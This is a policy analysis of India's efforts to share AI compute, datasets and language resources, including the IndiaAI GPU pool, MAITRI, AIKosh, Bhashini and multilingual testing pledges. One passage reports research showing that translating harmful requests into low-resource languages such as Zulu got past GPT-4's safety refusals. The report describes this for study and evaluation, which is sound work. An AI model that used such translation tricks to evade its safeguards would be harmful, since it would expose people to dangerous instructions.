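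The government is taking on more of that risk. In the latest bidding round, it plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance from the winning companies and allocate it to applicants, an official told Business Standard. This addresses the bidders' complaint about short contracts and could give users steadier access. If the purchase covers all 10,000 new chips around the clock, it will total 438 million GPU-hours, about 47 times what the government had approved for the 237 projects. At the average bid of ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹50 billion, roughly the mission's entire allocation for compute, and taxpayers would pay for any chips that stand idle.

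### Imported chips

The chip makers that Business Standard lists for the pool (Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google) are all American. News On AIR, reporting a minister's answer to parliament in March, noted that GPUs are also "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. A pool of chips inside India makes its users less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but the government still needs foreign suppliers to expand or replace it, and US permission where export controls apply.

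The next big addition to India's computing capacity will also depend on American chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement for a large supercomputer in India that the United Arab Emirates will pay for and the American company Cerebras will help build. The machine will operate under Indian rules, and its data will stay in the country. Joshi considers full independence unrealistic for most countries and sees arrangements like this as a reasonable compromise. India will control who uses the machine and what happens to the data, but it will not control whether it can buy another supercomputer like it.

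Dependence on imports is also the best argument for having some spare capacity. If supplies stopped, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working, and idle ones would immediately become valuable. But the idle chips would be useful for only a few years, and only if IndiaAI could give users access to them faster than it does now.

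## MAITRI, a platform for sharing AI resources between countries

MAITRI, the working group's other product, is India's proposal for a platform where governments can offer and find shared AI resources. The name is the Hindi word for friendship and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Saurabh Garg outlined the platform on 20 February 2026 in a short speech at the summit session on funding public-interest AI. Digital Watch's transcript of the speech appears to be the most detailed public account of MAITRI.

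### What Garg proposed

Garg said most of the countries his group consulted wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it. He named six pillars for the work: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context. He called compute "today's defining barrier". Capability means skills, which he thought countries could build through joint research and shared standards. Connectivity seems to mean linking innovators to compute and citizens to AI services. Compliance covers rules people can trust, and context covers systems that fit local languages and customs.

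MAITRI would be "a digital public good that countries can adopt, customize, and build upon". Participation would be voluntary and the design modular, so a country could presumably use the part for datasets without the part for compute. Garg mentioned sharing computing time for researchers and innovators, datasets that national laws allow a country to release, and open-source models. For compute, he wanted to raise utilisation rates and lower transaction costs, as a broker does by finding idle chips and reducing the paperwork of renting them.

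From this description, MAITRI could be a software package that each country installs to run its own portal, much as India runs the IndiaAI one. Kenya, for example, could copy the code, change it and list its own chips. The software would cost little to share, but a country with no chips would have an empty portal. MAITRI could also be an exchange on which a researcher in Nairobi books time on a GPU in Hyderabad. Somebody would then have to pay for the time, decide who goes first and settle disputes. The notes to Singh and Garg's interview suggest an exchange, because they describe a platform that connects governments and researchers to the building blocks of AI, so that no country has to start from scratch.

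The difference hardly matters for datasets and models, because a user anywhere can download a copy. A list with links would be useful, though the American company Hugging Face already runs one with well over a million models. MAITRI would have to offer something that list lacks, such as official datasets or a government's assurance that a licence is sound.

### What exists so far

MAITRI still appears to be a concept. As of December 2026, no government seems to have announced any software, members, budget or host organisation for it. Neither of India's co-chairs, Egypt and Kenya, appears to have said it would contribute anything. In October, India's communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, gave a speech on bringing AI to the Global South. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports his remarks on India's chips, data platform and standards but does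 not mention MAITRI.

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, loosely defines "public compute" as a government-funded scheme that provides compute to particular groups. IndiaAI's pool clearly meets this definition, but MAITRI will not until some government funds it.

### Pooling demand and paying for access

Garg spoke after the launch of a working paper, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*. Kalpa Impact, an organisation that works with governments and charities, prepared it with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Sushant Kumar of Kalpa Impact said the research had informed the working group's thinking. The organisers invited comments until 31 March, but no final version seems to have appeared.

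Published accounts describe the launch in more detail than the paper's text. Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* reports that the session ended with a roadmap of public and charitable funding, regional computing centres shared by several countries, compatible rules, and cooperation between developing countries. The article does not specify who would pay how much.

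Shaun Seow, head of the donor network Philanthropy Asia Alliance, offered the most practical version. Startups and charities would add up the GPU-hours they need and negotiate as a single large customer, and donors would subsidise part of the bill. The low bids in India's tender show that pooling demand can work. But India had one government to run the tender and guarantee its share of the payment. A group of charities in ten countries would first have to agree on who signs the contract and who pays if a member drops out.

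Donors can also help build data centres. Tsado and Miller (2025), in *Africa's AI moment*, suggest that charitable money should take the first losses if a project fails, which makes commercial lenders more willing to join. They would also use it to protect projects against exchange-rate swings and to subsidise users until a centre is busy enough to support itself. They expect the market to take five to seven years to develop. Chips are out of date within a few years, so a donor would probably have to pay for a second set before then.

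The choice between renting and buying compute is less clear than advocates suggest. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on cloud credits, the money gives ten startups an Nvidia A100 for five hours a day over two years. Spent on chips in Africa, it supports fifteen startups for ten hours a day over at least five years, or about 7.5 times as many hours in total.

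However, their cloud figures imply a price of about $33 an hour, roughly what an international cloud company charges for a server with eight A100s. A single A100 lists for about $4 an hour. If the purchase figures are for single chips, buying loses its price advantage. Buying would still help local engineers learn to install and run the machines, a benefit that an hourly price leaves out.

### How much compute Africa needs

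Shikoh Gitau, the chief executive of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, told the session that people ask for GPUs without knowing how many they need. She said Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, or 7.5 million over three years, and has about 5% of the annual amount, or 125,000 hours. Digital Watch's summary of the session describes demand as "scaling to" 7.5 million, which makes it sound as if annual demand will triple, but in the transcript 7.5 million is the total for three years.

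Africa's stated annual need of 2.5 million GPU-hours equals the output of about 285 GPUs running nonstop for a year. India could supply that with about 0.75% of its pool of roughly 38,000 GPUs. At ₹115 per GPU-hour, the average price that Indian providers bid, it would cost about $3.3 million, which is cheap by government standards.

Gitau's estimate comes from a "compute demand index" that Qhala had just released. Nigeria ranks first, which Gitau attributed to its 110 million internet users, large population, and strength in online commerce and financial services. She did not explain how the index converts such facts into GPU-hours. The total is close to an older figure from the Africa Green Compute Coalition, a group led by the UN Development Programme. Tsado and Miller used that figure, 7 million GPU-hours of unmet training demand over three years, in December 2025. Gitau also said "7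 million" at one point, so the two estimates may share a source.

The 5% is probably a share of people rather than of GPU-hours. Tsado and Lee had studied 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African data science network, and found that 5% had access to adequate compute. One per cent had GPUs on site, and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Colab, a Google service with a limited free tier. Qubit Hub, a computing centre that Qhala co-founded, correctly reports the 5% as a share of people in *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025). Gitau applied it to GPU-hours, and 5% of 2.5 million is exactly 125,000.

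Taken literally, 125,000 GPU-hours a year is what 14 GPUs would supply running all year, and Africa has more than 14. Morocco's Toubkal supercomputer alone has about 20 A100s and 12 H100s, according to *Take the Train*, a study of Africa's AI infrastructure (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026). Those 32 chips could supply 280,000 GPU-hours a year, though few African developers can use them. The 5% figure is therefore better evidence that most developers lack access than of how much hardware the continent has.

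Gitau also mentioned that Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, was installing 2,000 GPUs, and asked how many hours they would provide. They would provide 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times her estimate of what Africa needs. If the estimate were complete, Cassava alone could end the shortage, and MAITRI would have little left to do for the continent.

### What the estimate leaves out

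The biggest omission is inference. Gitau's figure covers training and research, and Manouan and colleagues describe the coalition's 7 million hours as demand for training alone. A chatbot for farmers needs GPUs for as long as it is in use, and it needs more as more farmers use it.

The estimate is also too small to cover training a large model. Sarvam AI's allocation in India, about 18 million GPU-hours, was more than twice Africa's stated need for three years, so a single African company with similar plans would make the estimate far too low.

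The British government's Sovereign AI Fund offers free compute to startups. Over 200 applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the scheme's first three months, according to the fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The average application was for about 335,000 hours, so seven or eight average applications add up to what Gitau said all of Africa needed in a year.

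| | GPU-hours | GPUs running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's current supply, according to Gitau | 125,000 a year | 14 |
| Africa's need, according to Gitau | 2.5 million a year | 285 |
| India's 237 approved projects | 9.3 million in total | 1,060 |
| Cassava's 2,000 GPUs | 17.5 million a year | 2,000 |
| Sarvam's six-month allocation | 18 million in total | 2,050 |
| British startups' requests | 67 million in total | 7,650 |
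| India's whole pool | 333 million a year | 38,000 |

The British figure exaggerates need, because applicants ask for more when the chips are free and they expect the committee to cut their request. Some of the hours may also cover several years of work. The African figure understates need. Tsado and Lee found that most of those who paid for cloud GPUs could afford only about $1,000 a month. People with that budget plan small projects, so an estimate based on their plans will be low. Tsado and Miller call the demand "latent", meaning it will appear once people can get the chips.

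Gitau's own remarks suggest a much larger need. She said Kenya might want a 200-megawatt facility and Burundi 50 megawatts. A modern GPU uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 50 megawatts would run about 33,000 of them. That is over 100 times the 285 GPUs that would meet her estimate for the continent. All of Africa's working data centres have a combined 500 to 600 megawatts, according to ThisDay's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026). Gitau may have given the megawatt figures offhand, or they may include years of growth and ordinary cloud services.

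Other proposed sums vary just as widely. Manouan and colleagues report that the coalition is seeking $150 million to meet its 7 million hours of demand. That is over $21 an hour, at least five times the list price of renting an A100, so the money must be for buildings, power and chips that will also serve later users. The consultancy Axum estimates that the continent needs $2.5 billion in investment by the end of the decade, according to Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa’s AI revolution* (2026).

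Gitau advises governments to train people, prepare datasets and find uses that someone will pay for before they work out how many GPUs to buy. In an earlier job at the African Development Bank, she saw computers that nobody had switched on three years after purchase. Qhala therefore has a second index, for "investment readiness", which measures whether a country has the electricity, talent and institutions to run a computing centre. Nigeria scores poorly on it despite its high demand. Tsado and Miller similarly report that many African data-centre operators already have underused racks.

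Gitau's figure of 2.5 million hours is therefore most useful as an initial request to donors, because it covers what today's small projects would need to keep going for a year. Gitau said she had used it this way with the UN Development Programme's team in Italy, who told her they had 1.5 million GPU-hours to donate.

### Distance, law, payment and priority

A country with too few chips could avoid many of these problems by borrowing time on someone else's. But Seow told the session that physical sharing between India and Indonesia would not work, because signals would take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between them and Indonesian law requires some data to stay in the country.

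His point about distance is too strong. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to go from New Delhi to Jakarta, about 5,000 kilometres away, and back. Real cables don't run straight, so the delay is longer, but a researcher whose training job takes three days will not notice an extra tenth of a second. The GPUs working on the job do have to be close together, because they exchange results constantly. Countries can therefore send whole jobs abroad, but they cannot easily combine 100 chips in India and 100 in Indonesia into one machine.

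In live services, a 100-millisecond delay makes little difference to a chatbot, which often takes a second or more to write its answer, but it lengthens every pause in a spoken conversation. This matters in Africa, where speech-based applications are becoming more common, according to Manouan and colleagues. They cite measurements showing that a signal's round trip from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. African users already experience delays in the range that Seow considers unworkable.

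A shared centre within Africa might not be faster. Nearly half of the traffic between African countries passes through exchange points on other continents, so data from Dakar to Nairobi may travel through Europe. Slow connections also make it hard to send the training data. Uploading 10 terabytes over a steady 100-megabit line takes more than nine days.

Legal limits are harder to overcome with engineering. Many governments require companies to store and process certain data inside the country, and Manouan and colleagues describe rules that differ widely among Senegal, Nigeria, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Benin and Morocco. The African Union wants data to move more freely across the continent, but its members have been slow to agree. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data took almost ten years to get the 15 ratifications it needed and came into force only in 2023.

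Such laws mostly affect sensitive data. A hospital that is barred from sending patient records to India could still train a model there on public medical text, download the weights and fine-tune them at home on its own records. Fine-tuning needs far fewer chips than the initial training. An exchange that helped countries split the work this way would avoid much of the legal problem, but each country would still need a few GPUs of its own.

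Payment is another obstacle. Cloud companies generally want an international bank card, and Manouan and colleagues cite a World Bank survey that found only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Most customers there prefer mobile money, which stores and sends funds by phone, but few cloud platforms accept it. Companies also charge in dollars, so when Nigeria's naira or Ghana's cedi falls, a startup's bill rises in local currency even if it uses no more computing time. A platform like MAITRI could help considerably by taking local payments from many small users and paying the provider in a single transaction.

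The owner of the chips also decides who uses them first. According to Tsado and Lee, African researchers using donated cloud credits rarely get newer GPUs and usually have to wait until users in the United States, or wherever the chips are, stop work. The credits run out within a few months. An Indian provider would have similar reasons to put paying Indian customers first, and American licensing rules on remote use of chips may add further conditions.

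India reportedly had about 25,700 idle GPUs in March 2026, and Gitau's entire request would take about 1% of them, so India cannot currently cite a shortage as a reason not to share. An African university could rent GPUs like any other customer under the plan for foreign rentals that Business Standard reported. India could also buy the 2.5 million GPU-hours itself and offer them through MAITRI, which would give the platform a first project for about 0.3% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

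### Europe's shared supercomputers

European countries already share computing time through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal body that the EU and a group of governments set up in 2018. It now has more than 30 member countries. They buy supercomputers together and place them in different countries, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The EU paid half the cost of LUMI, and EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's computing time to researchers across the member countries. Finland and about ten partner countries paid the rest, and they divide the remaining computing time roughly in proportion to their contributions. A researcher in Portugal can apply for time on LUMI and use it free of charge if expert reviewers approve the proposal.

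The partners fixed their shares before the machine started, so Finland cannot move Portuguese users to the back of the queue when Finnish demand rises. EU law also allows personal data to move between member states, and fast research networks connect their universities. All of this is hard to copy because the EU has a common budget and common courts, and its members are rich enough to pay for machines in another country.

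A smaller version would still be possible. Tsado and Miller describe a Tunisian startup incubator that shared one Nvidia system among eight young companies, which then attracted new investment. Three or four neighbouring governments could similarly share a few dozen GPUs if they agreed in advance on each country's hours. Qubit Hub calls for similar regional centres and joint purchasing. Rivalry may be the obstacle, since Manouan and colleagues see signs of competing projects in different parts of Africa.

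### The ITU's AI for Good Lab

India has also joined the AI for Good Lab, which, unlike MAITRI, has a host and participants. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs the lab, and India is one of ten pilot countries, with others in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. The ITU and India's telecommunications department held a workshop for the lab in New Delhi on 9 October 2026.

According to IANS, India contributes a model of shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure that the other countries can learn from. Participants discussed which parts of the economy should adopt AI first and how countries could share knowledge. They also discussed an "AI sandbox", a controlled setting where developers can check that a system is fair, robust and safe before releasing it to the public.

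The workshop report mentions no offer of GPU-hours to the other nine countries. Those countries could still learn much from India's experience, especially from the gap between how many chips its providers promised and how many people used. The ten countries would also make a sensible first group for MAITRI, since they already have an organisation to convene them.

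## Open datasets and language resources: AIKosh and Bhashini

Sharing datasets avoids most of the problems of sharing GPUs, and India has two public programmes for it. AIKosh is a website that hosts datasets and finished models on any subject. Bhashini collects speech and text in Indian languages and uses them to build translation and speech software.

### What AIKosh holds and who uses it

AIKosh belongs to the IndiaAI Mission. PIB counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models on the site in one February 2026 briefing and reported more than 9,500 datasets in another. Government departments supply some of the datasets, and universities and other outside contributors supply the rest. Users can also write code and test models in an online workspace.

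Under AIKosh's *Terms of Use*, datasets must be anonymised or contain no personal data. The contributor picks a licence from a menu and chooses whether the dataset is open, restricted or private. Any registered user can download an open dataset. Anyone can see that a restricted dataset exists, but the contributor has to approve each download. Only the contributor can see a private dataset.

AIKosh's registration process is set up for Indian users. According to its help page, individuals log in through MeriPehchaan, the Indian government's sign-on service, and organisations must upload a document such as an Indian tax certificate or company number, which a Kenyan university, for example, would not have. AIKosh is a national service, although India's issue note for the summit referred to "shared global Public Goods".

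AIKosh administrators approve contributors before they can upload, but the platform does not actively screen the content and gives no warranty that a dataset is accurate or that its licence is sound. It therefore lacks the official assurance that could set it apart from Hugging Face.

By December 2025, AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or roughly three downloads for each item it listed two months later. Download counts for individual datasets are also low. *Shrutilipi*, for example, contains over 6,400 hours of radio news in 12 Indian languages with matching text, the kind of data developers need to train speech recognition, but its AIKosh page showed 26 downloads in November 2026. AIKosh lists the same recordings a second time, with one download, so the official count of datasets includes at least one duplicate.

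These counters understate how much developers use the data. The Shrutilipi page lists a file size of zero and links to Hugging Face for the full description, so most developers probably download the recordings there. Foreign developers can get them there too.

*Accessing AI Data*, a critique from the Indian think tank IMPRI, credits AIKosh with supplying data for India's own AI models. It also points out that the ministry never set a target, which makes the site's usefulness hard to judge. A list of working products trained on AIKosh data would be better evidence than any download count. Contributors can already link a model to the datasets behind it on the site, but nobody verifies the links.

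### Why models do worse in some languages

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. *IndicParam* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages with few digital resources, compares how much text each language has. Marathi has about 1,900 times as much as Santali, a language of eastern India, but only 13 times as many speakers. Sanskrit, which very few people speak at home, has more text than Maithili, which has 14 million speakers. The comparison gives no figure for Rajasthani, which has about 26 million speakers.

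Much of what people say never becomes text. ThePrint's examples are Bengali voice notes and business calls that switch between Hindi and English. Some languages have no standard way of writing, and others have several. Santali speakers use at least five scripts, which divides an already small body of text.

The text that does exist is often unlike everyday language. Singh and colleagues cite research from Africa in which native speakers found digitised versions of their languages alien, because the text came largely from legislation and government documents. Shrutilipi has a similar weakness because it records newsreaders, who speak differently from most farmers.

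Singh and colleagues also warn that a model short of data may produce a fluent answer that borrows from "a different logic system". The simpler explanation is that the model's training data included little about local crops or local law, so it fills the gap with information about other places. Either way, the user gets a confident answer and may be unable to check it.

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before the model processes it, adds a further handicap. Developers usually build one by starting from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. Common English words end up as single tokens. Hindi needs more merges because each letter takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. If the sample contains little Hindi, few of those merges happen, and one Hindi word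 may take five or six tokens.

AI companies charge by the token. Suppose a clinic's appointment reminder takes 12 tokens in English and 36 in another language, at $5 per million tokens. Ten million reminders cost $600 in English and $1,800 in the other language. Each reminder also takes about three times as long to generate in that language, and only a third as much text fits in the model's input at once.

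Until recently, these were realistic numbers for Hindi. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it compared its old and new tokenisers by counting the tokens in one short greeting:

| Language | Old tokeniser | New tokeniser | Multiple of English, old | Multiple of English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
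| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

GPT-5, released in 2025, kept the new tokeniser. One greeting is a very small sample, but it suggests that the extra cost has mostly disappeared for the large Indian languages, at least with OpenAI's models. Text in Ol Chiki, Santali's own script, probably still splits into many more tokens, because web text contains so little of it.

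Accuracy has improved just as unevenly. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The model scored about 90% in Hindi but only about 80% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa.

A translated exam mostly tests whether a model can read the language. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a harder test, which experts wrote directly in Indian languages, Indian English and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) on subjects such as food, law and religion. GPT-5 scored only about a third of the marks. OpenAI had kept the questions that its models mostly failed, so an ordinary user would see far fewer errors. Still, a model that reads Hindi very well can evidently do much worse on questions about India.

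### How Bhashini collects language data

Bhashini aims to make AI work as well in Indian languages as it does in English by providing open datasets and tools, according to AI4Bharat's *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (2022). AI4Bharat, a research lab at the engineering institute IIT Madras, has produced many of the programme's datasets.

The public can contribute through Bhasha Daan, which means "language donation". Volunteers type out what they hear, read sentences aloud, translate text, describe what they see in images or check other people's work. They may stay anonymous, and their reward is a digital badge. Bhashini's *Bhasha Daan* page, which is undated, shows between 3,153 and 7,795 participants for each kind of task. In a country of 1.4 billion, that is at most about 22,000 people, since some may have done more than one kind.

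Volunteers' work also has limited uses. According to LDC-IL, a government consortium for language data, Bhashini's data falls into quality classes. Language experts working from scratch produce the best class, the only one with data good enough for benchmarks. Correcting a machine's output is quicker but may preserve the machine's biases. Bhasha Daan contributions are in a separate, crowdsourced class, so more volunteers would not by themselves give Bhashini better benchmarks.

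Organised recording projects have produced far more. With funding from Bhashini, AI4Bharat built IndicVoices, a collection of speech in all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. It had 7,348 hours from 16,237 speakers in March 2024, according to Inc42's *IIT-Madras’ AI4Bharat Unveils IndicVoices, Offers Access To 7,300 Hours Of Speech Datasets*. IndicVoices has since grown to 23,700 hours from 51,000 people in over 400 districts, an average of about 28 minutes per person. Only 8% is read aloud, and the rest is spontaneous speech and conversation. By December 2025, AI4Bharat had transcribed 11,200 hours, a little under half. Developers can make some use of untranscribed audio, but they need transcripts to train a system to recognise words.

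BhasaAnuvaad contains 44,400 hours of audio for speech translation, according to IndiaAI's *AI4Bharat unveils BhasaAnuvaad speech translation dataset in 13 languages*, but AI4Bharat scraped some of it from the web and generated some artificially. Its 13 languages do not include Santali, Bodo or Dogri, which have the least text. Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* sets a target of 150,000 hours from about a million people in all 773 districts. Collecting by district should capture dialects that a language-by-language collection would miss. The Indian Institute of Science runs Vaani with a partner organisation and funding from Google.

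### How well Bhashini works

Officials usually describe Bhashini by its coverage. The Press Information Bureau says it supports more than 36 languages for text and 22 for voice, and has over 350 models. Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* reports that a tool called Shrutlekh transcribed several sessions at a disaster conference and showed "practical utility". Neither account gives an error rate.

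The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. At 20%, a ten-word question contains two mistakes. Dropping a "please" hardly matters, but mishearing the name of a pesticide ruins the answer, and a farmer who cannot read cannot catch the error by checking a transcript.

The Press Information Bureau also describes Kisan e-Mitra, a government voice chatbot that answers farmers' questions about a cash-support scheme in 11 languages. It handles over 20,000 queries a day and has answered more than 9.5 million, far more use than AIKosh's counters show. But the bureau does not report how many of the answers were correct.

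For translation, the evidence is somewhat better. In 2023 AI4Bharat released IndicTrans2, the first openly available model to cover all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and it beat earlier systems on several benchmarks. But AI4Bharat had built some of those benchmarks itself, and general-purpose chatbots have improved greatly since then. Bhashini could show how it compares with commercial systems by publishing error rates for both, on the same recordings, in every language it supports.

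### Masakhane's community-led approach

In 2019, African researchers founded Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu. Its members, mostly volunteers, are researchers and native speakers who build datasets and tools for African languages. In one early project, they labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages and published the dataset openly.

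Bhasha Daan's volunteers complete tasks that a government programme designed, while Masakhane's members choose the problem, decide how to label the data and often co-author the paper. This work gives Masakhane's members skills and a professional record as well as a dataset. They also notice when a category that works in English makes no sense in their own language.

Masakhane has no government backer that can pay to record 51,000 people, and much of its work has depended on grants and volunteers' spare time. Bhashini has the funding but gives its contributors little say. Singh and colleagues, who praise both projects, recommend combining the two approaches in permanent local language centres where speakers, teachers and specialists document everyday speech, with steady pay for the people who label and check it.

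### The companies' promise to test more languages

On 19 February 2026, India's electronics minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary. The first is for companies to publish statistics on how people use AI. In the second, thirteen developers agreed to strengthen the testing of their systems across languages and cultures, particularly underrepresented ones. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described both as safety commitments, though the published summaries set no safety standard.

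The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven of the thirteen: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere from North America, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 countries. It gives no deadline for the language tests and mentions no minimum number of languages, so a company could keep the promise by adding one language.

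Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the promise but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found some languages with millions of users in only one benchmark. Many tests are also translated from English. A health test written for Americans, for example, may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. Bhatia and colleagues want outside researchers to run tests without being chosen by companies or threatened with legal action, and companies to publish detailed results regularly.

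No signatory seems to have published a progress report on the language promise by December 2026. The best-documented work began before the summit. OpenAI released IndQA in November 2025. Days before the commitments, Anthropic said it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages and was helping to build tests on agriculture and law.

Anthropic's partners in that work, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, had already developed a large test called Samiksha with Microsoft. Karya is an Indian company that pays people, many of them in rural areas, to produce data for AI. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report in *Samiksha* that they first interviewed 14 civil society organisations about what people need to know on health, law, education and money. Paid native speakers then wrote over 23,000 questions in 11 languages, including English. One question is how to change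 gynaecologists without awkwardness, because the current one tells the patient's mother everything. People may well ask a chatbot this, though no medical exam would include it.

The team put the questions to 17 models. Native speakers made 150,000 assessments of the answers, and AI judges made about ten times as many. The human and AI judges disagreed significantly. Companies rely heavily on AI judges because they are cheap, but given this disagreement, a company could use them to test dozens of languages and still not know how well its model serves those languages' speakers. The researchers made the AI judges more reliable by adjusting them to match the human ratings, which still requires paying native speakers in each language.

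All three efforts concentrate on widely spoken languages. Santali, Bodo, Dogri and Maithili are not among Anthropic's ten languages or those covered by IndQA and Samiksha. The choice makes commercial sense, since the companies can still reach most Indians, but it does little for the "underrepresented" languages in the promise.

### Safety training in less common languages

Most of the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests is in English and a few other large languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University tested whether refusals carried over to other languages. They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests in English and about half in Zulu. When the researchers tried each request in four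 less common languages, 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of them.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have known about this weakness for three years. In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and found smaller gaps. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against requests designed to trick them. Like the Samiksha team, the institutes found that automated judges needed human checking.

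Those two models were not the strongest of their day, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026. All ten languages also had more text available than Santali or Bodo. The companies could produce the missing evidence by keeping their promise, but only if they test refusals as well as helpfulness. A model that gives good farming advice in Bodo might also give instructions in Bodo that it would refuse to give in English.

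A second safety problem affects many more people. Someone who asks about a drug dose in a language the model handles badly may get a wrong answer even though no one intends harm. More training data and better tests would reduce both problems.

### Who gains from open data

Open datasets have helped Indian developers. Few startups could afford to record thousands of hours of speech themselves. BharatGen, a publicly funded group that builds Indian AI models, trains its text, speech and vision models on open datasets, according to Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras. BharatGen used recordings of different dialects from Maharashtra to build a tool that assesses students' spoken English more fairly.

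Shrutilipi and IndicVoices both carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them commercially if they credit the source. Google or OpenAI can train on them as freely as a startup in Pune can, and because they have far more chips, they can probably get more out of the same data. An Indian company may then have to compete with a foreign model that learned Marathi from data the Indian government paid for. The people whose voices are in the datasets have no claim on either company's revenue.

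Local developers can still use the data when foreign companies use it too, and speakers benefit if a chatbot they already use gets better at their language. Restricting the data might even favour the large companies, which can pay for permission or make their own recordings. The stronger complaint is about payment and control, because a community gives something valuable and a company sells it back as a service without anyone having asked the community for its terms.

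Some communities have written their own licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days through a community competition. It requires outsiders to get permission to use the data and to return benefits to Māori. In Africa, a group at the University of Pretoria drew up the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones.

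Such licences are hard to administer. Somebody has to decide who may speak for the community, which is feasible for a Māori broadcaster with local trust but much harder for 99 million Marathi speakers. A startup that wants to combine five datasets may have to negotiate five agreements. Enforcement is also difficult because an outsider can rarely tell which recordings went into a finished model. Even if IndicVoices adopted a new licence, anyone who already has it under the current terms could keep using it.

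Paying contributors avoids most of these difficulties, because they get the money no matter who uses the data later. It also costs little compared with chips. If transcribing and checking an hour of speech takes ten hours of work at ₹400 (about $4.60) an hour, transcribing the remaining 12,500 hours of IndicVoices would cost ₹50 million, or about $575,000. That is 0.05% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget and about a twentieth of the GPU subsidy that Sarvam AI received. The comparison strongly supports Nishant Sahdev's argument for putting public money into language data before chips.

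Some paid workers will rush or let a chatbot do the job, so a second person has to check the results. Singh and colleagues add that workers need protection from disturbing material. Language changes, so a dataset collected only once slowly goes out of date. BMZ Digital's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a report from a German-funded project in India, treats maintaining open-source infrastructure as a separate problem from building the datasets.

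For large languages such as Hindi and Marathi, it is probably best to pay contributors and release the data under open licences, since foreign companies can already find plenty of text elsewhere. Community licences make more sense for a small language with a trusted local institution, because the community's recordings may be most of the data that exists, which gives outsiders a reason to negotiate. AIKosh's restricted setting already lets such an institution approve each download, but AIKosh takes no responsibility if a user breaks the licence.

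## The Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons

AIKosh mainly serves Indian users, but the summit produced two collections for every country to use. The Global AI Impact Commons gathers accounts of AI projects that have worked, and the Trusted AI Commons gathers tools for checking whether an AI system is safe and fair. Neither supplies computing power or frontier models.

### What each one contains

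The Impact Commons came from the working group on economic growth and social good. It is meant to help with what Singh and colleagues call "pilot purgatory", where a trial goes well but nobody expands it. Each entry uses a standard format that lists the project's results, its partners, how they measured the benefit, and the technology, money and staff another country would need to copy it. A health ministry could use this to compare two tools that do the same job. Carnegie India, where Singh and colleagues work, contributed to the Commons, so their criticisms of it deserve more weight than their praise.

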